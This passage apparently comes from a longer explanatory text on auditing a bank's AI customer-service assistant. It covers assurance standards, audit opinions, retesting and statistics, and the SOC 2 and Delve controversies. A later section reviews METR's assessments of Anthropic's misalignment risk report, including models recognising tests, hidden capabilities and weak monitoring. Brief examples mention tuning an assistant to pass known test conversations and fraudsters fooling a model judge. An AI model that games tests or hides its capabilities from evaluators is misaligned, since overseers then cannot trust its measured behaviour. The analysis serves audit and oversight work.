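Identifying the cause usually takes the most work. Writing that "the assistant does not recognise distress" would only repeat the observation. The gap in the instructions is a real cause, but if the bank fixed only that, the fault could easily return, because the engineers' test score rises whenever the assistant keeps a difficult conversation. The next round of tuning would again encourage the assistant to keep such conversations.

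An action such as "improve the treatment of vulnerable customers" is no use, because nobody could test whether the bank had done it. The managers should design the fix themselves, since the auditor will have to judge it later.

### Five forms of conclusion

The form of the conclusion depends on what the bank orders and how much evidence it will pay for. American accountants call a reasonable-assurance engagement an "examination" and a limited-assurance engagement a "review".

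| Form | Wording it might take at the bank | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit rating | "Hand-overs: unsatisfactory" | The findings, weighed on the bank's own scale |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "Of 1,200 payments, 36 had no approval" | Only the checks that the client agreed to |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the assistant broke the criterion | Less than for reasonable assurance, but enough to be meaningful |
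| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the assistant met the criterion in all material respects" | Enough to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely |
| Certificate | "The AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001" | An audit of the management system, within a stated scope |

A rating means little until the organisation defines the scale. The IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* (2025) treats the significance of a single finding separately from the conclusion of a whole engagement. The IIA's *IPPF Updates* (2026) mentions a companion tool for rating both consistently against defined criteria, with some room for judgment. The bank might define "unsatisfactory" as at least one open finding through which customers can lose money, and two auditors would then probably give the same rating.

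In agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the results without an opinion. Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) sets out the US rules. The checks must be likely to give consistent results, so the accountant can compare payments with approval records but can't judge whether replies are helpful. The client acknowledges that the checks suit its purpose, and the accountant warns in the report that they may not suit anyone else's. "Findings" means any factual results, good or bad, and readers have to decide whether 36 missing approvals are too many. US standards class this work as attestation, but the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international assurance standard, does not count it as assurance.

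Readers can easily overestimate limited assurance, because an auditor who does little work may well notice nothing wrong. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarise the auditor's work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

The gap in evidence can be wide. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains that a US review relies mainly on questioning staff and analysing figures, though questions alone aren't enough. Under the proposal, a reviewer would not have to obtain evidence that the information is accurate and complete. Someone reviewing the bank's assistant could therefore rely on the log without comparing it with the supplier's invoices, and might never learn of the 9,600 missing calls. If adopted, the new rules would apply to engagements beginning on or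 after 15 June 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

For reasonable assurance, the IAASB asks the auditor to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level" but gives no percentage. A 95% confidence interval isn't enough to show that the risk is acceptably low, because it accounts only for sampling error. The auditor could also be wrong because reviewers misread the rubric or the log was incomplete.

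Who did the measuring also matters. In an attestation engagement, the bank measures its own failure rate and the auditor gives a conclusion on the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the rate, as this auditor did with the 800 conversations. Under the IAASB's rules, the bank can't turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by copying the auditor's figures into a statement and signing it.

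### Unqualified, qualified, adverse, or no conclusion

The IAASB distinguishes four outcomes. A problem is "material" if it could influence readers' decisions, and "pervasive" if, for example, it affects a substantial part of what the auditor examined.

| Outcome | When the auditor gives it | A case at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | No material problem | All failure rates are within their limits and the log is complete |
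| Qualified ("except for") | A material problem that isn't pervasive, or a gap in the evidence of that size | All is well except for the payments released on two Sundays |
| Adverse | A problem both material and pervasive | The bank states that the assistant met its criteria, but it failed most of them |
| Disclaimer | A gap in the evidence so wide that no conclusion is possible | The software deleted most of the quarter's conversations |

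The PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, defines qualified and adverse opinions on financial statements in much the same way in *AS 3105*.

If the bank states that its assistant met all three criteria for the quarter, the auditor should give an adverse conclusion. Payments failed in 4% of the sampled conversations against a limit of 0.1%, and hardship advice in 10% against a limit of 1%. The report must also describe the missing log records, since the IAASB requires auditors who find both a failure and a gap in the evidence to report both.

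The result for prices was inconclusive, at 3% with an interval that includes the 2% limit. The auditor shouldn't disclaim a conclusion on prices yet, because reading more of these conversations might settle the question. The IAASB expects auditors to try to obtain further evidence where needed. It also allows separate conclusions on separate aspects, even at different levels of assurance, so the bank could get a clear answer on payments while the auditor reads more conversations about prices.

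Suppose instead that the bank admits in its statement that the assistant failed on payments and hardship. The statement is then true. If the contract requires a conclusion on the statement itself, the IAASB lets the auditor give an unqualified one, with a paragraph that draws attention to the admitted failures. A customer who saw only the word "unqualified" would misunderstand the result. US rules avoid this because a qualified or adverse opinion must address the subject matter, even when management has admitted the problem, as CPA Academy explains.

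Under current US rules, a reviewer who lacks evidence can't issue a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer. The 2026 proposal would allow both, but Journal of Accountancy reports that a reviewer should withdraw where practicable if the possible errors are material and pervasive.

### What the report must state

A reader in December needs to know whether an August report still applies to the assistant on the screen. These entries would let the reader find out:

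| Item | Entry in the bank's report |
|---|---|
| Application | Customer-service assistant on the website and in the app, including the payment hold and its reviewers |
| Versions | February model until 18 May, then the May version; instructions 14 until 2 June, then 15 |
| Dates | Period: 1 April to 30 June 2026; report: 28 August 2026 |
| Exclusions | Training of the rented model; the bank's general ledger |
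| Sample | 800 conversations, drawn at random within three groups of 300, 300 and 200 |
| Thresholds | Failures in at most 2% (prices), 0.1% (payments) and 1% (hardship) of conversations, fixed before the quarter |
| Results | The failure rate for each group, with its interval |
| Missing evidence | 9,600 unlogged calls to the model on two mornings in May |

The IAASB adds formal elements, including the addressee, each party's responsibilities, the level of assurance and the ethical requirements that apply to the auditor. It also asks auditors to keep the conclusion clearly separate from recommendations. This is sensible, because a bank could otherwise quote favourable comments about its plans as if they were the audit's conclusion.

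The auditor has to consider relevant events up to the report's date of 28 August, such as a new model in July, but does not have to do further testing after that. If a fact that would have changed the report comes to light in October, the auditor must still respond to it.

The audit period is harder to choose when the system keeps changing. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint paper by the AICPA and CPA Canada, which CPA Canada announced in July 2025 in *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*. The paper warns that evidence from one point in time may lose its relevance as an AI system evolves, and discusses periods of perhaps six months or a year. A year at the bank might include four versions of the model. A single average could hide one version's poor results, so the report should give results for each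 version where the sample is large enough.

### Four signatures

People at the bank may say that "audit signed it off", although the auditor has no business approving the assistant for release. Four different people or groups sign, and each takes responsibility for something else:

| Signature | Who signs | What the signer takes responsibility for |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The assistant's owner | This version passed its tests and may serve customers |
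| Risk acceptance | An executive who can stop the assistant | The bank will run it despite named faults until a set date |
| Statement to the auditor | The managers responsible for the assistant | They have disclosed everything relevant they know of, and they stand by their own figures |
| Audit report | The auditor | Sufficient evidence supports the conclusion |

The owner shouldn't also accept the risk, because an owner with a launch date to meet will tend to find it acceptable. The executive who accepts it needs to see the numbers. "I accept the residual risk" is too vague. A statement such as "The payment tool stays on until 30 September although about 4% of its conversations contain a failure, and staff will check every payment in the meantime" at least records what the executive knew. An executive can accept a loss for the bank this way, but can't waive a customer's legal rights.

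Management's statement, which auditors call a written representation, must be dated as close as practicable to the audit report, and never after it. The IAASB requires the auditor to compare the statement with the other evidence. If the head of payments writes that staff reviewed every large payment but the log shows otherwise, the auditor has to ask how far to trust his other statements. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor discusses the refusal with them, reconsiders their integrity and decides how it affects the conclusion.

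The auditor signs in the firm's name, their own name or both, depending on the country. A language-model specialist may have helped to judge the conversations, but under the IAASB's rules the auditor remains solely responsible for the conclusion. The auditor must also understand the specialist's field well enough to evaluate the work, so an accountant who can't explain why the model judge's count needed correcting shouldn't sign a report that relies on that count.

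### When the signer could not have checked

A signature identifies who is answerable for a decision. It is evidence about the assistant only if the signer could check the claim and did. Suppose a bank executive signs a statement that the AI company never trained its model on customers' messages. The executive can't know this, but could honestly state that the company promised it in a contract and that the bank can't verify it.

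The IAASB tells auditors to consider whether signers can be expected to be well informed. Even a routine form may be signed by someone who isn't. In US agreed-upon procedures, the written statement comes from whoever hired the accountant. If a retailer ordered checks on a bank's assistant, the retailer would sign the statement without having seen the bank's log. RSM, an accounting firm, notes in its reply to the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE Amendments* (2026) that the accountant should then consider asking the responsible organisation for a statement as well.

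The time between opening a report and approving the release is another clue to how carefully the signer reviewed it. If the owner opened an 80-page test report at 17:04 and approved the release at 17:10, the signature adds almost nothing to the report. The bank could ask signers to write down what they read, whom they relied on for the rest and what nobody checked.

### The FDA's warning letter

On 2 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a homeopathic drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors also found that it had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it hadn't known this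 was legally required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

The FDA did not object to the use of AI for drafting. It told the company that it must review AI-generated documents for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, and that its failure to do so broke an existing regulation. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work again, an authorised person in its quality unit must check and approve whatever an AI agent drafts or recommends. The letter doesn't specify how to do the review or how long it should take.

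The AI left out the validation, and proofreading wouldn't have caught that because it checks only what is written. A reviewer needs a list of legal requirements from another source and has to check the documents for each one. If the bank lets a model draft its risk assessment, whoever signs it needs the same kind of list.

The letter is weak evidence that AI caused the company's troubles, because the company could have broken the rules even if it had copied its documents from a textbook. Inspectors also saw insects and filth, and the company had released products without microbiological tests. It had trusted its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable, much as a bank might trust a model supplier's test scores.

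Even so, the case matters to companies that use AI in regulated work. In *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis sees it as a sign that the FDA now looks at AI in manufacturing and quality work, after earlier letters about the regulatory status of AI products. The firm adds that companies remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including its omissions.

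### Changes that call for a new audit

The auditor and the bank should agree in advance which changes will reopen the audit, and how much of it:

| Change | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| New model version | All criteria, with a new sample |
| New tool or wider permissions | The tool, its limits and the hand-overs it requires |
| New subject or document source | Answers on that subject, and who keeps the documents current |
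| New group of users, such as customers writing in another language | A separate sample of their conversations |
| Changed payment hold, or fewer reviewers | The design of the control and the reviewers' catch rate |
| New law or stricter threshold | The existing evidence first, then whatever it leaves unanswered |
| Serious incident | Its cause, and other conversations with the same cause |

A reworded greeting needs none of this. But after a dozen small edits, the instructions may have little in common with the text the auditor examined. The bank could require a new sample after, for example, ten edits or twelve months, whichever comes first.

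The alert should come from the log, because a trigger that depends on change requests would have missed the supplier's new model on 18 May.

### Follow-up and retesting

In September the assistant's owner reports that the hand-over problem is fixed. The auditor records the action as "reported complete" and leaves the finding open until a test confirms the repair. The IIA's *Communicating Final Engagement Results* treats monitoring action plans as part of the reporting process.

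The FDA had rejected the Michigan company's first response to the inspection because it lacked supporting documents and adequate evidence of repairs. In its letter, the agency gave the company 15 working days to explain what it had done and advised it to hire a qualified consultant, who should also check whether the corrections were complete and effective. The agency may also re-inspect the factory.

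Written responses to an audit also need checking. Britain's medicines regulator received AI-generated replies to its inspections that cited nonexistent regulations, according to *How Auditors Are Tackling AI in Life Sciences* (2026), a blog post by Saram Consulting, which sells AI tools to the industry. One reply about patient safety ran to 90 pages and raised the inspectors' reading time from about 4 hours to more than 20.

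At the bank, the auditor retests the hand-overs in this order:

1. Compare the live instructions with the corrected text, and confirm that the release test now counts a missed hand-over as a failure.
2. Repeat the five test conversations about distress that the assistant missed.
3. Hold new ones in different words, since the engineers may have tuned the assistant to the old five.
4. Read a random sample of customers' conversations from after the repair.
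5. Check that unnecessary hand-overs haven't swamped the contact centre.

Ten new test conversations without a miss would only rule out miss rates above 26% for conversations of that kind. The auditor should therefore run more, ideally the 59 needed to rule out rates above 5%.

Customers' conversations are harder to judge. Suppose the auditor again reads 400 that the assistant kept and finds one miss, down from four. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the assistant hadn't changed, five misses would still split at least this favourably between the two samples about 19% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 1% to 0.25%, the auditor would need about 1,700 conversations in each sample. A validated model judge could reduce the reading by sorting the conversations first.

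If the retest fails, the finding stays open with a new deadline. If the owner misses that deadline too, the auditor reports it to the audit committee, and the executive who accepted the risk until 30 September has to either accept it again or switch off the part that doesn't work.

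## How far an audit can certify reliability

Suppose the bank repairs every fault and its assistant meets all three criteria in the first quarter of 2027. The auditor will sign a statement that, from 1 January to 31 March, the payment hold and the other stated controls worked and failures stayed within the bank's limits. This is a narrower claim than "certified reliable", which the marketing department would like to announce. A customer who opens the app in April needs the assistant to be reliable then, but the auditor's statement covers only conversations up to 31 March.

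The modest statement supports the strong one only if several other things are true:

- the auditor examined enough conversations to reveal the failures that matter;
- the assistant stays the same after March;
- customers keep using it as they did, and nobody finds a new way to attack it;
- the criteria cover what customers need;
- the auditor had no reason to overlook anything.

All of these are doubtful to some degree, though the bank can do something about each.

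### Rare failures

The assistant fails too often if it helps send a customer's savings to a stranger in even one of every 10,000 conversations. The bank might want a rate below one in 100,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. Reading them would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work, and the bank has only 200,000 conversations a quarter.

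A model judge could do most of the reading. If it wrongly flags 3% of good conversations, people have to check about 9,000 flagged conversations, which takes a manageable 750 hours instead of 25,000. If it catches only 80% of failures, auditors need a larger but still manageable sample of about 375,000 conversations to support the same conclusion.

The judge was validated on ordinary failures, because there were hardly any rare ones to use, so the 80% figure may not hold for rare failures. Suppose a fraudster coaches customers to describe the stranger as their landlord. If the judge also treats the story as true, it catches none of these cases, and its 375,000 clean verdicts provide no evidence about how often they occur. The auditor can write 50 such conversations and count how many the judge flags, but can only test tricks that somebody has thought of.

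Layered controls are a better reply, since a bank doesn't need a model that almost never errs if something else stops the error. Suppose the assistant prepares a wrong payment in one of every 1,000 payment conversations. A filter stops 90% of the wrong payments, reviewers stop 60% of those that get past the filter, and the customer's own confirmation stops 80% of the rest:

1/1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.8 in 100,000

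The auditor can measure each of these rates with a few hundred or a few thousand cases, without having to observe a one-in-100,000 event. But multiplying the rates is valid only if each layer's catch rate still holds for the cases the previous layer missed. A faulty payment that passed the filter probably looks more normal than most. If reviewers stop only 10% of such payments and customers stop only half of the remainder, the result is 4.5 in 100,000, more than five times the calculated rate. The auditor should therefore test the reviewers with faulty payments that have already passed the filter, rather than a fresh set. Many claims about layered safeguards have not been tested this way, although the test takes little extra work.

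### A changed model

When the supplier introduced a new model on 18 May, the bank's earlier tests became poor evidence of the assistant's reliability. Certifiers can address this problem by retesting regularly, for example every quarter, as AIUC-1 requires.

Retesting every quarter helps, but a model introduced between tests runs untested until the next one. If the bank had tested on 1 April and again on 1 July, the new model would have handled about 97,000 conversations before the second test. If changes fall on random dates, the average wait is about six and a half weeks. Testing before each switch would eliminate the wait, provided the bank learns of the switch in advance.

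Rare failures are harder to rule out when the system changes often. If the supplier replaces its model every quarter, each version handles at most 200,000 conversations. Even if a perfect judge read them all and found no failures, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above 1.5 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take more conversations than a version handles before the supplier replaces it. For conversations about hardship, of which there are 2,000 a quarter, the auditor could at best rule out failure rates above about 0.15%.

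Some of the old evidence remains valid when the model is replaced. The review desk's catch rate, the completeness of the log and the time it takes to shut down the assistant depend mostly on people and ordinary software. An auditor can reuse much of the evidence about these controls after checking that the new model hasn't changed what the reviewers see. This is another reason to prefer an argument based on layered controls to one based on the model's own score.

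### New uses and hostile users

A random sample of conversations from January to March shows only how customers used the assistant in those months. If a popular video in April recommended the assistant for help with tax returns, which none of the sampled conversations covered, the failure rate could rise even though neither the bank nor its supplier had changed anything.

A failure rate becomes less meaningful when fraudsters use the assistant. An honest customer who stumbles on a wording that makes the assistant break its rules will probably never use it again, but a fraudster will use it repeatedly. A weakness that caused one failure in 200,000 conversations last quarter could therefore cause hundreds next week, even if last quarter's rate was correct.

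The usual response is monitoring, and its effectiveness depends on what the bank monitors. Suppose staff read a random 1% of the day's 2,200 conversations, and a fraudster succeeds in 20 conversations a day. The chance of catching at least one on a given day is 18% (1 − 0.99^20). On average the bank would need five or six days to notice, by which time about 110 customers might have lost money. An alert triggered when several customers pay the same new account could catch the fraud within hours.

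Monitoring therefore lets the bank promise that it will notice a new kind of failure quickly and stop it, rather than that the system is reliable. An auditor can test this by planting a harmless imitation of an attack and timing the response. This promise may reassure customers less than a certificate of reliability would, but the bank has a reasonable chance of keeping it.

### Passing without helping

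The hardship criterion requires the assistant to state deadlines, rights and available help correctly and to leave out nothing relevant. An assistant could satisfy it by answering every question with 900 words of rules, even though a customer who has just lost his job may stop reading before the line about pausing his loan payments.

The auditor could look at what customers did afterwards. Suppose 20% of customers who heard about the pause from the assistant applied for it, compared with 45% of those who heard from an employee. The gap would be worrying but not conclusive, because customers who insist on speaking to an employee may also be more determined to apply. If the bank assigned some customers to employees at random for a few weeks, the comparison would be fair. The bank could then set a criterion for the share of entitled customers who apply.

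This is a good reply to the objection, but it works only after someone has noticed the gap between the criterion and the need. An audit can expose such gaps if the auditor reads conversations in full and reports apparent problems that the criteria don't cover, but it can't guarantee that none remain.

### The client pays, and the case of SOC 2

An auditor whom the bank can replace has a reason to be lenient. Defenders of the system argue that accreditation, licensing and liability counter this incentive. *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a Journal of Accountancy podcast, explains that US state law reserves engagements such as SOC 2 for licensed accountants, who must follow ethics and independence rules. Accountants who ignore the standards risk losing their licence. SOC 2 has had these protections for years, so it is a fair test of whether they work.

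In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reported that dozens of software companies now sell tools that collect evidence from a client's systems, and some promise a result in weeks or even hours. Most of these companies aren't accounting firms and can't sign SOC reports, so some refer their clients to accountants in their own networks. An accountant who depends on these referrals has to please the software company as well as the client.

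Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, said that any five reports from such an arrangement could be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap providers, so its staff have an interest in criticizing them. The software companies reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The accountants partly agree, because collecting evidence automatically is better than taking dozens of screenshots.

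In May, the AICPA's Peer Review Board, which oversees accountants' checks of one another's work, alerted reviewers to engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. An engagement that doesn't respond to the client's own risks fails the professional standards. The board also warned that reviewing a single file is often not enough, because a template can look fine on its own. Where the risk is high, reviewers often compare about five engagements from different partners.

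A bank that receives SOC 2 reports from several suppliers can make the same comparison. If the reports on a payroll company and an AI company list the same controls and sample sizes in the same wording, the auditor probably didn't think hard about either company.

The accusations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, go much further. In March 2026 an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver published *Delve*, which included what the group described as a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. The group alleged that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. The American Bazaar quotes the group's claim that Delve supplied "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". The group also accused Delve of writing auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped them.

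Delve rejected the accusations as misleading. It said that it issues no reports itself, that independent licensed auditors reach the conclusions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It described the disputed documents as templates, which other compliance companies also provide.

The reply doesn't settle the matter, because the central allegation is that the auditors were independent in name only. Their working papers would be better evidence, since an accountant who tested a control can produce the items selected, the dates and the questions that came up. The allegations are unproven until someone with access to those papers reports on them, and they concern one company and the firms around it, not SOC 2 reports in general.

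IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if an audit report turns out to be worthless, liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certificate. If so, the threat of liability for auditors protects a bank that relies on its supplier's audit less than some suggest. The bank might have a claim against the supplier's auditor, but it would first have to deal with its own customers and regulator.

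### Compulsory audits in New York

New York City made audits compulsory and public. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to decide on hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, post the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The law mostly concerns older kinds of AI that score or rank applicants. These are easier to audit than a chat assistant, because the auditor mainly has to count who got through:

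impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool lets through 30% of the men and 18% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post this figure and comply, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit doesn't cover whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

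For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider couldn't tell whether an employer that posted nothing was exempt or had ignored the law.

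The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Several instances may concern the same company, so 17 out of 32 can't be read as the share of companies that broke the law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints.

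The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The agency has since promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations.

The numbers in the published bias audits may be correct, but a legal duty to be audited accomplishes little if the audited party decides whether the duty applies and nobody looks for missing reports. A law requiring audits of generative AI would face the same problem, and its auditors would also have to do harder work than counting.

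### Agreeing with a conclusion but doubting the methods

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed a safety argument by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also listed limitations, including that its models might recognise when they were being tested more often than it believed.

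METR published its view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

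An auditor's reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Suppose an auditor concludes that the bank's assistant can't lose customers much money, because it can't send more than 100 euros. The conclusion is correct, but it isn't evidence that the filter or the reviewers work well, and it stops being valid when the bank raises the limit. METR's agreement similarly depends on the models' abilities, which are growing quickly. A certificate that recorded only "risk: low" would have left out this dependence.

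The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from models that automate AI research. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that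 Anthropic had made redactions.

Readers could follow most of the reasoning in the October review, whose reviewers had seen rather little. METR had seen much more in November, but readers had to take more of its judgment on trust. A bank's auditor faces a smaller version of this trade-off when the evidence is customers' private letters, but can usually quote an anonymised case.

People also disagree about whether readers should trust METR. Anthropic, which has signed the White House accord on outside auditors, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR has staff with close social ties to AI companies. METR disclosed these ties itself. Gyges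 argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

Gyges wrote in September, before either review appeared. METR's public criticism since then is some evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic. METR also had an effect on an earlier risk report. METR (2026) issued a second version of its May review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's text. But the objection about authority stands, because as long as a company can veto a review, readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a harsher one.

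### What each side would accept as proof

| Group | Would accept | Would still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Sufficient evidence that stated controls worked over a stated period | A promise about the future |
| Technical evaluators | Demanding tests of the current version, with deep access | Good scores on tests that the model may have recognised or trained on |
| Critics | Published evidence, and an examiner whom the company can't choose, edit or dismiss | A signature without the evidence behind it |
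| Insurers | A measured failure rate and a record of losses | Any rate that leaves out faults common to many clients |

*SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), a notice from the accounting firm AAFCPAs, warns that SOC reports alone don't guarantee that controls work as intended. The firm sells the qualified professional examinations it recommends, but its warning is consistent with attestation standards. Even reasonable assurance covers only the subject and period stated in the report, and most misunderstandings begin when a client shortens the auditor's conclusion for its website.

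Technical evaluators are more interested in how a system behaves under pressure, and some doubt that there is anything to certify yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

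Cotra is right about that risk, but the argument doesn't apply to most of the bank's criteria. Two auditors can look up whether an overdraft costs 9 or 12 euros and find the same answer. An audit can certify the most about the assistant's answers about fees, less about its treatment of distressed customers, and the least about the underlying model's hidden aims. A single certificate that covered all three at the same level of confidence would be misleading.

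Some critics would replace the occasional report with a live view of the supplier's systems. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, contrasts the contents of a report with what is happening inside the supplier's environment. A live view would shorten the time a switched-off control goes unnoticed. But the supplier would choose what the view displays, so an auditor would have to check it much as the bank's auditor checked the log.

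Insurers can cover an AI system without being certain it is reliable, because they can charge for the uncertainty. Armilla, which sells insurance against AI errors through Lloyd's of London, told the Financial Times in 2025 that a policy might, for example, pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from an initial 95% to 85%. Such a policy can cover even an unreliable chatbot, as long as the starting figure is accurate. An insurer that took that figure from a careless audit could lose money.

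The bank's test figures could mislead the insurer. If it took the product team's 93.3% as the starting point and later measured 85.9%, the estimate for customers' actual mix of questions, it would see a fall of 7.4 points even though the assistant hadn't changed.

Audits of single companies also miss the risk that insurers have most reason to fear, which is that many clients have losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 50 banks, each with a 2% chance of a large AI loss in a given quarter. It expects one such loss a quarter. If the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same quarter is about one in 20 million. But if all 50 banks use the same model and a fault in that model would cause the losses, there is a 2% chance of 50 losses at once. Each of the 50 audits could report the 2% correctly, but the insurer would still need to ask every client which model it uses.

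Insurers could eventually supply the best evidence on this dispute, because they see which certified agents later cause claims. A company such as AIUC, which certifies agents and earns commission on their insurance, could publish how often certified agents cause claims compared with similar uncertified agents. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so a lower claim rate wouldn't prove that the audits had caused it. But if certified agents caused claims as often as the others, it would be hard to argue that certification helps buyers judge reliability.
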